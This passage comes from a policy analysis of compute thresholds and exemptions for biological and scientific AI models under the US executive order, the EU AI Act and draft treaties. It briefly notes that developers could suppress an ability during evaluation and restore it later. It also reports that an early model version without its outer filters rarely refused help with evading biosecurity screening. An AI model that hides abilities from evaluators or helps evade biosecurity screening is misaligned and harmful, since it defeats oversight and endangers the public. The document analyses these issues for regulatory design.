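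The framework would do almost no direct harm to science for several years. Its duties for developers include no stricter or more lenient rule for scientific models, so a weather or protein model from Google would be covered if it passed 10²⁵ FLOP. None of Google's models in the table above has used even a hundredth of that. Developers could still train models past the threshold. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the draft bill, the government could block a model's release or use only if it posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

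The details of Anthropic's draft bill may change. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates thought the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that the company promised revisions. Congress also has a rival bill, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, which she updated in November, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

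The financial condition protects small laboratories better than a high compute threshold could, because it doesn't weaken as chips get cheaper. But it also exempts small developers of biological models, even though biological weapons come first on Anthropic's list of catastrophic risks. The Arc Institute could train a successor to Evo 2 with 10²⁶ FLOP, on any sequences, without becoming a covered developer, as long as it stayed below both financial limits. Anthropic suggests that governments may later need a threshold based on capabilities, since dangerous models may come to need less compute. Such a threshold would cover small biological developers only if it applied without the financial condition.

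## Can a domain-specific model be told apart from a general one?

A lower threshold for biology models and an exemption for narrow scientific models both require an official to decide which models are domain-specific. The developer of a protein model would like it to count as general to avoid the lower threshold, while the developer of a general model would like it to count as narrow to get the exemption.

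### Adding other data to a biological model

The 2023 executive order applied its threshold of 10²³ operations only to models trained "primarily" on biological sequences. Epoch AI pointed out that a general model could train on every known protein sequence without being subject to that threshold. In its example, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would typically process about ten trillion tokens. The main public databases held roughly 7 billion distinct protein sequences at the time. If these average 250 amino acids, with one token for each, they come to 1.75 trillion tokens, or 17.5% of the data. The rest could be ordinary text, and the developer would not have had to report the model because 10²⁵ is below the order's general threshold of 10²⁶.

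Such a model would use about 1.75 × 10²⁴ FLOP on proteins, which is 17 times the biology threshold and more than the total used to train the largest ESM3. If "primarily" means more than half, a mixed model just under 10²⁶ FLOP could use almost 5 × 10²⁵ on biological sequences, 500 times the amount that would make a purely biological model reportable.

Meta's Galactica-120B, a language model for science released in 2022, took more than 10²³ operations to train, and its data included UniProt and RefSeq, two large sequence databases. Biological data made up only a minority of the training data, so Epoch AI concluded that the lower threshold probably did not apply. Meta released Galactica a year before the order, so it can't have chosen the mixture to avoid reporting. Other scientific language models may well fall outside the biology threshold even if their developers aren't trying to avoid it.

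To dilute biology to a minority of the training, the developer of a protein model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would have to use at least as much compute again on other data, which would cost about $700,000 at 2024 rental rates. Nobody would spend that to avoid a report costing $33,000 a year, but it might be worth spending to escape a licence or a ban, especially if the added text also let users give the model instructions in plain English.

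The order also left open how to measure the share. A model that reads DNA one letter at a time needs six times as many tokens for a genome as one that reads six letters at a time. The same DNA data could therefore make up most of the training tokens in one design but a minority in the other.

A regulator could close much of the gap by counting the operations spent on biological sequences, regardless of what else the model was trained on. In Epoch AI's example, a threshold of 10²³ FLOP would then apply once biology made up 1% of the data. For a model just under 10²⁶ FLOP, 0.1% would be enough, so most developers of large language models would have to search their data for sequences. Standard software can run this search, but the rule would no longer apply only to specialised models.

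Someone would also have to check the developer's figures. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let inspectors examine the training data in monitored runs, with logging and other restrictions to protect trade secrets, health records and classified material. The executive order included no comparable inspections, so officials would have had to rely largely on what companies told them.

### Presenting a general model as a narrow one

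Exemptions based on a model's purpose can easily extend to models with broad abilities. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research* describes a language model tuned for scientific work, including reading the literature, planning experiments and analysing data. The model's market is specialised, but these tasks need broad competence. An exemption for medical technology could plausibly cover GPT-Rosalind, but an exemption limited to models with a few fixed tasks should not.

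Definitions based on ability are better, though some cases remain hard to classify. Keep The Future Human defines strong generality to include a significant ability to learn new tasks as well as breadth. MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and video games, counts as strongly general, but image generators do not.

Protein language models fall between domain-specific and general models. They learn to fill in missing amino acids and can also rank the effects of mutations without being specifically trained to, but they can't do anything outside biology. Epoch AI notes that researchers have adapted even AlphaFold 2 to predict how several protein chains fit together and whether changing one amino acid disrupts a human protein. These adaptations make it hard to call AlphaFold 2's set of tasks "fixed", but they don't make it any more likely to escape human control.

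For people worried about loss of control, the ability to use language or write software is probably a more useful dividing line than the number of scientific tasks a model can do. The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models rely partly on a language test. A model trained only on atmospheric measurements can't follow written instructions, and an official could confirm this quickly.

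A developer could also train a narrow model under an exemption and broaden it later. A weather or protein model seems a poor starting point for a chatbot, because little of what it had learned would help with language and the developer would still have to do most of the language training. Scientific language models are a greater concern. A model like Galactica has already learned to read and write from scientific papers, so turning it into a general assistant would probably take much less work.

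A better definition of a narrow system could help here. Keep The Future Human counts a system as strongly autonomous if it "can easily be made to perform" complex tasks without much supervision, and it requires a "passive" system to remain limited even after modest modification. Its definition of a narrow system has no such condition. If a narrow model had to stay narrow after modest further training, many scientific language models would not qualify, while weather models still would.

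### Counting compute when training continues

Further training makes it harder to say how much compute a model has used. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four techniques that could let developers improve a model without crossing a threshold in the executive order or the EU's AI Act.

| Technique | What the developer does | Proposed remedy |
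|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains a finished model further | Count the added compute if it exceeds 15% of the original |
| Model reuse, including distillation | Uses an existing model to help train a new one | Assume a saving of up to about tenfold |
| Model expansion | Enlarges a trained model and continues training | Assume a saving of 20–76% |
| Extra compute in use | Spends more computation on each answer | Take this compute into account as well |

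Pistillo and Villalobos chose the 15% rule because fine-tuning produced a statistically significant gain of about 2% in language models' performance once it reached 14.4% of the original compute. This is a reasonable basis for a rule about general ability, but it works poorly for domain-specific models. They note that fine-tuning can have a large effect on narrow tasks. One of their examples is Minerva, a language model that Google fine-tuned on mathematics with less than a tenth of the original compute.

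The rule would also permit a lot of biological training. For a general model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, 15% is 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer could use that much compute to train on protein sequences, again more than the total for the largest ESM3, without adding anything to the official count. The finished model would also not be "primarily" biological.

A fixed limit on additional training avoids this problem. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated a large model as a new covered model if a developer fine-tuned it with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million. Copies with less fine-tuning would have counted as derivatives of the original. The bill's compute threshold for fine-tuning was meant for frontier models and is 300 times the order's biology threshold. The draft treaty's ceiling of 10²³ FLOP on further training of existing models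 is much closer to what a biology rule would need.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output, is harder to account for. Pistillo and Villalobos propose that regulators multiply a distilled model's training compute by ten, so a model trained with 2 × 10²² FLOP would count as 2 × 10²³. They acknowledge that their estimates of how much compute distillation saves come from experiments that were not designed to measure this. The savings could be quite different for protein models.

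*Keep The Future Human* instead adds the larger model's entire training compute. Its method traces back through all the computation that contributed to a model, including data preparation, and stops only where a person has significantly changed the material. This could cover trivial uses of AI. For example, a laboratory that used a chatbot trained with 10²⁶ FLOP to sort its protein data might have to report more than 10²⁶ FLOP for a tiny model. Biologists also use predicted data heavily, and one AlphaFold database contains 214 million predicted structures. Any rule that counts inherited compute would need an exception for uses that transfer little ability to the new model.

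### General models that design proteins

Even with perfect accounting, the distinction matters less if general-purpose models can do the specialised work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, reported that GPT-6 models can do some of it. The main test was to design minibinders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target. Finding such a protein is an early step in developing some drugs.

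GPT-6.2 proposed three-dimensional protein shapes by reasoning and writing ordinary code. A specialised model, SolubleMPNN, chose the amino acid sequences, and two others, Boltz-2 and ESMFold2, filtered the candidates. OpenAI's laboratory partner Onava made 322 of the designs and found that 35 of them (10.9%) bound their targets, which were the human proteins PD-L1, IL-7Rα, TrkA, VEGF-A and IL-17A. *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each target had at least one successful design, but IL-17A accounted for 18 of the 35 and TrkA for only one.

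RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, achieved 19% in its original paper, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (凤凰网, 2026). The comparison is only rough because the experiments differed. On MotifBench, a computer test of designing proteins around a required structural feature, an unreleased OpenAI model succeeded with 43.7% of its designs, against 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. Computer tests of protein models are often of limited value, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*, an account of its earlier specialised protein model GPT-4b micro.

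The general models did better when they started from a known structure and only had to write a new sequence for it. Faisal reports that 85% of the designs for one target and 62% for another bound successfully. The general models were much worse at predicting a protein's structure from its sequence. OpenAI's best internal model averaged 0.38 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, while ESMFold2 scored 0.93. OpenAI also warned that some of its benchmark results may partly reflect memorisation, since the test structures were public.

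Anthropic had tried a different division of labour three months earlier. In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, Shanehsazzadeh (2026) gave two general-purpose Claude models a cloud computing budget and left every design decision to them. The models researched the targets, installed and ran open-source design programs, and chose which proteins to test. Their instructions were about 16,000 words long, and a third of that was scientific guidance, so they did not have to work out the whole procedure.

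| | OpenAI's minibinder test | Anthropic's test |
|---|---|---|
| General models | GPT-6.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview |
| Work done by the general models | Proposing protein shapes | Planning, running the design programs, choosing designs |
| Work done by specialised models | Writing sequences, filtering | Generating shapes and sequences, scoring |
| Targets with at least one binder | 5 of 5 | 14 of 15 |
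| Designs that bound | 35 of 322 (11%) | 354 of 1,320 (27%) |

Of Claude's 90 designs for one target, 28 bound to it, compared with 9 of 245 in a recent open competition. The computing budget for a campaign against a single target was $10,000. All the specialised models were free to download, which Shanehsazzadeh says puts such work within reach of any laboratory.

General models can also recreate specialised tools. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests AI models, found in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that this earlier OpenAI model excelled at reproducing published biological AI tools and carrying out protein design workflows.

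### Effects on a lower threshold

A lower threshold for specialised models protects less if general models below the ordinary threshold have the same abilities. Some general models may already come close. Sam McCandlish has said that most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, so one or both models in the protein experiment could fall below the order's general threshold. Its biology threshold would not apply to them either, since neither is primarily a biological model.

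If Sacks is right that the leading models are near 10²⁷ FLOP, GPT-6.2 may well have been trained with more than 10²⁶, and the general threshold would then cover it. But if training methods keep improving at their recent pace, a model with the same abilities would need only about 10²⁶ FLOP two years from now.

Supporters of the lower threshold can reply that access matters as much as ability. OpenAI runs GPT-6.2 on its own servers and can refuse dangerous requests, whereas most biological developers publish their weights. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) partly supports this. Every version with the full production safeguards refused requests for help evading biosecurity screening. But an early version with the outer filters switched off rarely refused, and OpenAI corrected this only after SecureBio reported it. The protection therefore depends on the company's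 safeguards and on independent testing, and would be much weaker for a general model with public weights.

They can also point out that the general models still needed specialised ones. In OpenAI's minibinder test, specialised models wrote the sequences and selected the candidates. Claude also relied on specialised models throughout. Restricting those tools would have limited both projects. But a threshold of 10²³ might not cover them, since AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1, the forerunner of one of OpenAI's filters, were below it. A new reporting duty would also have no effect on the many such tools already on researchers' own computers.

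Rules based on training data have a similar problem, because counting biological sequences could miss some of a model's ability. In a passage quoted by the Japanese news site らぼまる in *OpenAI、GPT-6が専用モデルなしでタンパク質構造と配列を設計できると発表* (2026), OpenAI suggests that its models draw on mathematics, physics and chemistry as well as biology when they reason about proteins. Testing what general models can do in biology would be more reliable. A lower threshold could still give officials early notice of specialised models whose developers plan to publish them.

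### Effects on an exemption

General models that can do biology also weaken one argument for exempting narrow models from a compute cap. If scientists can combine an existing general model with small open-source tools, as Anthropic did, they lose less when a cap prevents someone from training a very large protein model. How much less they lose depends on whether the cap lets people keep using existing general models.

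Specialised models are still far better at some tasks, as the gap between 0.38 and 0.93 in structure prediction shows. Anthropic's agents were useful partly because they could run good specialised programs. Better general models may therefore make new specialised ones more valuable.

People who fear loss of control can accept that general models do useful science and still want the exemption. They would rather researchers got the same results from tools that can't plan or act on their own, even if human experts had to spend days running the software.

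The greater difficulty is that officials can no longer take scientific success as a sign that a model is narrow. A company seeking an exemption for a large general model could now show them laboratory results for proteins the model had designed, and truthfully describe its medical value. To find out what the model can't do, officials would have to test it on unrelated tasks, such as writing software. They would also have to repeat the tests after some further training, because a developer could suppress an ability for the tests and restore it later.

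## How the EU AI Act treats biological and physical-science models

EU officials already have to distinguish general-purpose models from narrow ones. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline of the law, the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The developer of a narrow scientific model therefore has no duties under the rules for general-purpose models, but a company that builds the model into a medical device may have duties under the rules for AI systems.

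The Act sets no separate threshold for any scientific field. It is lenient towards narrow models because its rules for models do not cover them. It could also be strict towards biology, because the European Commission can impose the heaviest duties on a model well below the usual threshold and may consider, among other factors, whether the model handles biological sequences. It is unclear whether the Commission could use this power on a model that handles only biological sequences.

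### The language test

The Act defines a general-purpose model by its generality and the wide range of tasks it can perform, but gives no figures. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can either generate language (text, including computer code, or audio, including speech) or produce images or video from text.

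The compute figure is based on a recital, an explanatory passage that precedes the articles of an EU law. The recital suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. By the usual formula, a model with a billion parameters reaches 10²³ FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*, a note from the Irish law firm MHC, reports that the Commission's first draft used 10²² FLOP. The Commission raised the figure because its examples of models below 10²³ came from academic groups and research non-profits, which it did not consider typical of the developers the Act is for.

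Under the European guidelines, a biological model can exceed 10²³ floating-point operations of training compute and still not count as a general-purpose AI model, because it does not generate language. The match with the biology threshold in Executive Order 14110 therefore seems to be a coincidence.

The Commission justifies the language condition by saying that models can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other kind of output gives them such a wide range of abilities. It accepts that image and video models are usually narrower, but considers them flexible enough to include. It also wanted a test that small developers could apply easily. It calls training compute an imperfect proxy for generality and says it may use benchmarks in future.

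Its examples of models outside the definition of a general-purpose model include one trained with 10²⁴ FLOP specifically to model "weather patterns or physical systems". A chess model of that size is also outside, as is a speech-transcription model, which produces text but can do only a narrow set of tasks. Conversely, a model that fails the test still counts as general-purpose if, exceptionally, it is general and competent at many different tasks.

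The table applies the test to some of the models discussed earlier.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10²³? | Generates language? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast (weather) | 8.5 × 10²¹ | No | No | Outside |
| AlphaFold 3 (protein structure) | 5.5 × 10²² | No | No | Outside |
| ESM3, open version (proteins) | 2.7 × 10²¹ | No | No | Outside |
| ESM3, largest version (proteins) | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No | Outside, unless exceptionally general |
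| Evo 2 (DNA) | 2.25 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No | Outside, unless exceptionally general |
| Intern-S1 (scientific language model) | 5.6 × 10²⁴ | Yes | Yes | General-purpose |

GraphCast and AlphaFold 3 would not count as general-purpose models even without the language condition. For now, the condition mostly benefits developers of the largest biological sequence models, although the Commission's example is about weather.

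Scientific language models get less relief from the Act's obligations, but a laboratory that adapts someone else's model may have no provider's duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company takes on these duties for a modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Intern-S1's additional training used about 18% of the compute used to train its Qwen3 base, which is below that limit. A laboratory that started from a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP could use 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train it further on protein sequences, more than was used for all of Evo 2's training, and still stay below the limit.

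### The research exemption

The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. A university can therefore train and test a model without becoming a provider, however general the model is.

After a model is released, its treatment under the Act depends on whether the release counts as placing it on the market. The Act defines this as supplying the model in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. A company that offers a protein model through an online service clearly meets this definition, but a non-profit institute that posts its model's weights for other scientists could argue that it does not.

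Melissa Hopkins, an adviser at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, describes the Act's research exemptions as narrow in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law* (2025), because they cover only models developed solely for scientific research. Hopkins thinks the largest ESM3 model and many future biological models fall outside them. This is persuasive for ESM3, which a company built and sells access to, but less clear for Evo 2. An exemption for non-commercial science may therefore cover the openly published models that are easiest to obtain.

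### Systemic risk and Annex XIII

The Act's heaviest duties apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk. Their developers must test the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It presumes that a general-purpose model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

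A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed this threshold or will do so. The Commission expects developers to estimate total training compute before the main training run, so it may learn of a model before training starts. Training can go ahead in the meantime. A developer can contest the classification by showing that the model is not among the most advanced, which might help the maker of a large language model that is good at chemistry but mediocre at everything else. The developer cannot use safeguards as grounds for contesting it.

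The Commission can designate a general-purpose model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, and must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) points out that only one of these criteria concerns compute. Another concerns the types of input and output a model handles, and Qureshi and colleagues stress that the annex names biological sequences as an example.

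### Whether ESM3 is general-purpose

Qureshi and colleagues compared ESM3 with each part of the Act's definition. ESM3 easily meets the requirement that developers can build the model into other products, because they can use its predictions to screen mutations or choose proteins for laboratory tests. Even its smallest version has 1.4 billion parameters, more than the one billion mentioned in the recital.

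The Act doesn't say whether a model that can do many tasks within one field is general enough to count as general-purpose. ESM3, for example, can generate new protein sequences, predict their structures, find sequences to fit a given structure and suggest what a protein does. A biologist would call these distinct tasks, but they all concern proteins. Another recital gives text, audio, images and video as examples of what general-purpose models produce, which suggests that legislators had media made for people in mind. A third mentions chemical and biological risks and lower barriers to weapons development, which suggests a wider concern.

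The Commission's guidelines give strong grounds for excluding ESM3. It does not process or generate human language, and a protein model is closer to the excluded model of "physical systems" than to a chatbot. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present. They report that Moulange, Nelson and Wünn found in January 2025 that specialist models fit poorly into the Act. That finding predates the guidelines, so the gap is partly in the law itself.

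They credited the open ESM3 with the largest version's training compute, so they missed that the open model fails the compute criterion as well as the language one. The Commission excludes a model that sings lyrics because it can do little else, and a model with no human language can still qualify through the exception for unusually general models. The singing example therefore doesn't show, as they argue, that the Commission must exclude every model without language.

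Hopkins uses that exception as one of two ways to include ESM3. The largest version can store knowledge about proteins and reason across their sequence, structure and function, which Hopkins compares to the abilities the Commission values in language models. Biological models also combine well, because one model's output can be another's input. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* gives some support to this broader idea of generality, since it puts ESM3 and Evo 2 in the same "general-purpose" category as leading language models. But Epoch AI was sorting biological models by what they do, and a model can be general among biological tools without being general in the Act's sense.

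The other route is to treat protein sequences as a language. The guidelines refer to generating "language" without specifying human language, and Nvidia has called Evo 2 a model of the "language of life". The Commission's Joint Research Centre used a similar phrase in the title of its August 2026 announcement about biological models. This reading seems strained because the Commission chose language for the broad abilities it gives a model, and a model that generates amino acid sequences cannot discuss history or write software.

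### Whether designation could reach it

Hopkins agrees with Qureshi and colleagues that the Commission can designate only a model that already counts as general-purpose. The reference to biological sequences in Annex XIII doesn't remove this requirement. The reference is still useful even if models that specialise in sequences can never qualify, because many general models handle sequences too. The Commission could apply it to a language model trained partly on proteins, or to one that has learned to design them.

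The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission could therefore decide that ESM3 is general-purpose even though it fails the language test. It would then have to show that ESM3's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act doesn't clearly specify whether to compare them across all subjects, where ESM3 would be less capable than an ordinary chatbot, or on protein design alone, where the case for equivalence would be much stronger.

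*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* adds that a model must both have high capabilities and pose a systemic risk as the Act defines it. Serious, foreseeable harm to public health would qualify if it could spread widely. The evidence that ESM3 poses such a risk is weak, since researchers dispute how much tools like it would help an attacker. A designation would probably face a legal challenge on this point.

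Even a successful designation would take time to have any effect. ESM3 came out in 2024, and developers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission also could not recall copies of the open version that people have already downloaded. EvolutionaryScale already restricts access to the larger versions, which is the main precaution Qureshi and colleagues have in mind.

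### Four remedies

Qureshi and colleagues propose four remedies, which the EU could combine. The quickest is for the Commission to interpret generality broadly and designate ESM3. Hopkins worries that case-by-case decisions would treat similar models unevenly and leave out any model that nobody brought to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. New guidance for all biological models would avoid both problems.

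The second remedy is to revise the guidelines, which the Commission could do alone. It could drop the language condition, make an exception to it, or count a model as general if it performs many different tasks within one field. Dropping the condition would cover the largest ESM3 and Evo 2, but also a weather model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, whose developer would have to show that it was narrow. Counting tasks within one field could have a similar effect, since Microsoft's Aurora forecasts both weather and air pollution. An exception for biological sequences would be more precise. None of these changes would cover the open ESM3 unless the Commission also lowered the compute figure or treated the model as exceptionally general.

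The third remedy is to amend the Act so that the Commission could designate any model that met the Annex XIII criteria, whether or not it was general-purpose. This is the clearest solution for people who worry about biological misuse, because the Commission could designate a protein model without first deciding whether it was general-purpose. Amending the Act would be slow, though legislators did amend other parts of it in 2026.

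Finally, the EU could use other laws. Its export controls cover some biotechnology with both civilian and military uses, but not the weights of biological models. Adding these weights could limit transfers abroad, but would not prevent misuse inside the EU and would do little about weights that are already public. The proposed European Biotech Act could require developers to assess the risks of biological tools directly. Qureshi and colleagues consider designation the easiest short-term step and would prefer to combine it with revised guidelines.

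### The case for leaving these models out

The basic duties for general-purpose models are poorly suited to biological models. Developers must write documentation for companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Commission justifies the copyright rules by the vast amounts of text, images and video used to train general-purpose models, a reason that hardly applies to a model trained on a public database of proteins.

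Developers of free, open-source models can also avoid most of the documentation duties unless the model has systemic risk. If the Commission classified Evo 2 as general-purpose and did nothing else, its developers might need only a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The summary could be useful because the choice of training data affects what a biological model can do with dangerous viruses. But a regulator could ask for this summary without classifying the model as general-purpose.

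A broader definition would also be harder to apply. *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models* proposes measuring generality across four areas of ability, including comprehension and logical reasoning, and combining the scores. A protein model would presumably score low because it cannot answer most of the questions. If regulators accept competence at many tasks within one field, they need a way to count those tasks, because nearly every scientific tool can do several.

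Another objection is that new rules would harm European science. Hopkins replies that only the most powerful models would face the strictest duties and that the research exemption protects academic work. This reply is stronger for universities than for start-ups, which have to sell what they make. In *Artificial Intelligence for Biology* (2026), Ruiz Serra, Fortuna and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre found only one EU institution, the Technical University of Munich, among the world's 20 leading developers of biological models. They also found that EU supercomputers could train even the largest models they surveyed, so new rules might affect European laboratories more if they began to use that capacity.

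Ruiz Serra and colleagues add that researchers are still developing methods for assessing how people might misuse these models. This makes designation harder to justify, but it also means that the exclusion of biological models is not based on evidence that they are safe. The strongest argument for excluding them is that the general-purpose rules are unsuited to them, and someone who accepts this argument can still support a separate rule for hazardous biological models.

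### The position in December 2026

The Commission gained full enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. By early December there was no sign that it had designated a biological model or revised the language test to include one.

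*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the scientific panel that can ask for a designation now has a chair and vice-chair, and that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The Commission has so far focused on the developers of general models.

The 10²⁵ FLOP threshold also appears unchanged. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Erben and colleagues recommend using the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models and reviewing it regularly. If tens of models have passed it since April, as expected, it now covers more models than Erben and colleagues recommend.

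Raising the systemic-risk threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP would make no direct difference to ESM3 or Evo 2, which are below 10²⁵ and fail the language test anyway. It could matter more for general models that can design proteins. Anthropic has said that it trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so the Act would no longer presume that those models pose systemic risk. The Commission could still classify them as posing systemic risk based on their capabilities, but it would have to justify doing so.

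*Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI in October 2026, makes nine recommendations for models with systemic risk. It finds that developers have wide discretion over how they test for biological risk and what they tell the AI Office. Developers use different methods and points of comparison, so officials can't easily compare the results. The recommendations include a standard format for reporting how much a model helps with biological tasks, tests of whether safeguards withstand misuse, and a specified response for each level of dangerous ability.

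GovAI also wants developers to assess trusted-access programmes, in which selected users get a version of a model with different restrictions. Most tests so far have covered only the standard public version. Biologists are obvious candidates, and a general model with fewer restrictions could run specialised protein-design software for them. Under the current guidelines, the general model's developer would have to assess the biological risk, while the specialised software's developers would usually have no duties under the Act's rules for models.

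## Can one regime hold both directions?

A government might want both early warning of dangerous biological models and a cap on general AI that leaves room for useful science. It would then need a stricter rule and a more lenient one for the same protein models. Most of the apparent contradiction arises because each rule is measured against its own general compute threshold, and those thresholds differ by a factor of 100.

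### Where the rules conflict

Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and lowered it to 10²³ for biology. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP but lets a technical body raise that limit for approved projects. "Stricter" and "more lenient" describe only the direction of these adjustments, and the treaty can be harsher on a developer despite its exemption. Under the order, the developer of a protein model trained with 5 × 10²³ FLOP had to report it. Under the treaty, which requires prior approval for every run above 10²² FLOP, the same developer could not start without written consent from American and Chinese inspectors.

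Some treaty proposals set even lower general thresholds. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists proposals that would begin regulating at thresholds from 10²¹ FLOP (Miotti and Wasil) to 10²⁵ FLOP (the campaign group PauseAI). A general threshold of 10²¹ FLOP is a hundred times below the order's biology threshold and would cover even the small open version of ESM3. A regime that strict does not need a separate threshold for biology, since lower thresholds for hazardous fields are useful mainly when the general threshold is high. Exemptions for science are useful mainly in regimes with low general thresholds.

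For the same reason, a legislator could not simply copy both sets of numbers into one law. A general reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have no effect if a ban began at 10²⁴. A combined regime needs a general reporting threshold below its general cap, and can then adjust each for particular fields.

The two rules also address different risks, though they overlap a little. The order mostly requested test results about misuse, with self-replication the main exception (Federal Register, 2023). Scher and colleagues worry mainly about loss of control, but they list strong controls on misuse among the conditions countries might require before lifting the treaty's restrictions. If countries require those controls before ending the treaty, it would be odd to ignore them when granting exemptions.

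Biology is the hard case because the order singled it out as dangerous, while the treaty names medical technology as a candidate for exemption. Both judgments could be right about the same model. A developer can be allowed to train a model and still have to report it, and the treaty keeps exempted runs above the cap under the technical body's oversight. The two approaches would conflict only if an exemption from the cap also released the developer from oversight, or if the stricter rule for biology were itself a ban.

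### When a field merits both adjustments

A simple model shows how one field can deserve a lower reporting threshold and a higher cap at once. It is a new illustration, not one from the literature, and all its numbers are invented. A duty is worth imposing at training compute C when the harm it averts exceeds the benefit it costs:

a × H(C) > b × B(C) + k

H(C) is the expected harm from a model trained with C FLOP if there is no duty, and B(C) is its expected benefit. The duty prevents a share *a* of the harm, removes a share *b* of the benefit, and has a fixed administrative cost *k*.

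Suppose a report averts 10% of the harm, preserves all the benefit and costs $0.1 million. It is then worth requiring once the expected harm exceeds $1 million. A ban averts all the harm but eliminates all the benefit, so it is worth imposing once the expected harm exceeds the benefit. In the table, both kinds of model have the same benefits, in millions of dollars. Harm increases tenfold at each step for biological models and a hundredfold for general ones.

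| Training compute | Benefit of either model | Harm, biological model | Rule for biology | Harm, general model | General rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 100 | 0.2 | None | 0.001 | None |
| 10²³ FLOP | 200 | 2 | Report | 0.1 | None |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 400 | 20 | Report | 10 | Report |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 800 | 200 | Report | 1,000 | Ban |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 1,600 | 2,000 | Ban | 100,000 | Ban |

On these numbers, reporting should begin at 10²³ FLOP for biological models and 10²⁴ for general ones, while the ban should begin at 10²⁶ for biological models and 10²⁵ for general ones. The biological models are more dangerous when small, but their danger grows more slowly. That roughly combines the views of people worried about misuse, who think modest biological models can already do harm, and people worried about loss of control, who think general models become much more dangerous as they get larger.

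Greater benefits could have the same effect. Reporting is a small burden, so the case for requiring it depends on the amount of harm, whereas the case for a ban depends on harm relative to benefit. If biological models were more harmful than general ones at every size, but also far more beneficial, they could merit both a lower reporting threshold and a higher cap.

However, the result depends heavily on the assumed harm. If the harm from biological models were a hundred times greater than in the table, a ban on them should begin at 10²⁴ FLOP, below the general cap. If it were a hundred times smaller, even reporting would not be worthwhile until 10²⁵ FLOP. Researchers who disagree about whether biological tools add to real-world risk could easily have estimates that differ by that much, and nobody has measured either harm curve. The calculation also assumes that a ban averts all the harm.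 A ban would avert much less if people could get the same abilities from existing tools or from a general-purpose model.

### Four models under four regimes

The existing rules and proposals already produce very different results for real models. The table assumes that a developer within each regime's reach trains the same model from scratch. (In reality, the order could not reach the Chinese developers of xTrimoPGLM-100B and DeepSeek-V3.)

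| Model and training compute | US order (revoked) | EU AI Act | MIRI draft treaty | Aguirre's tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast, weather, 8.5 × 10²¹ FLOP | No duty | Outside the rules for general-purpose models | No duty | RT-1, no duties before training |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B, protein, 6 × 10²³ FLOP | Report | Outside, unless exceptionally general | Prior approval | Probably RT-1 |
| ESM3, largest version, protein, 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Report | Outside, unless exceptionally general | Banned without an exemption | Probably RT-1 |
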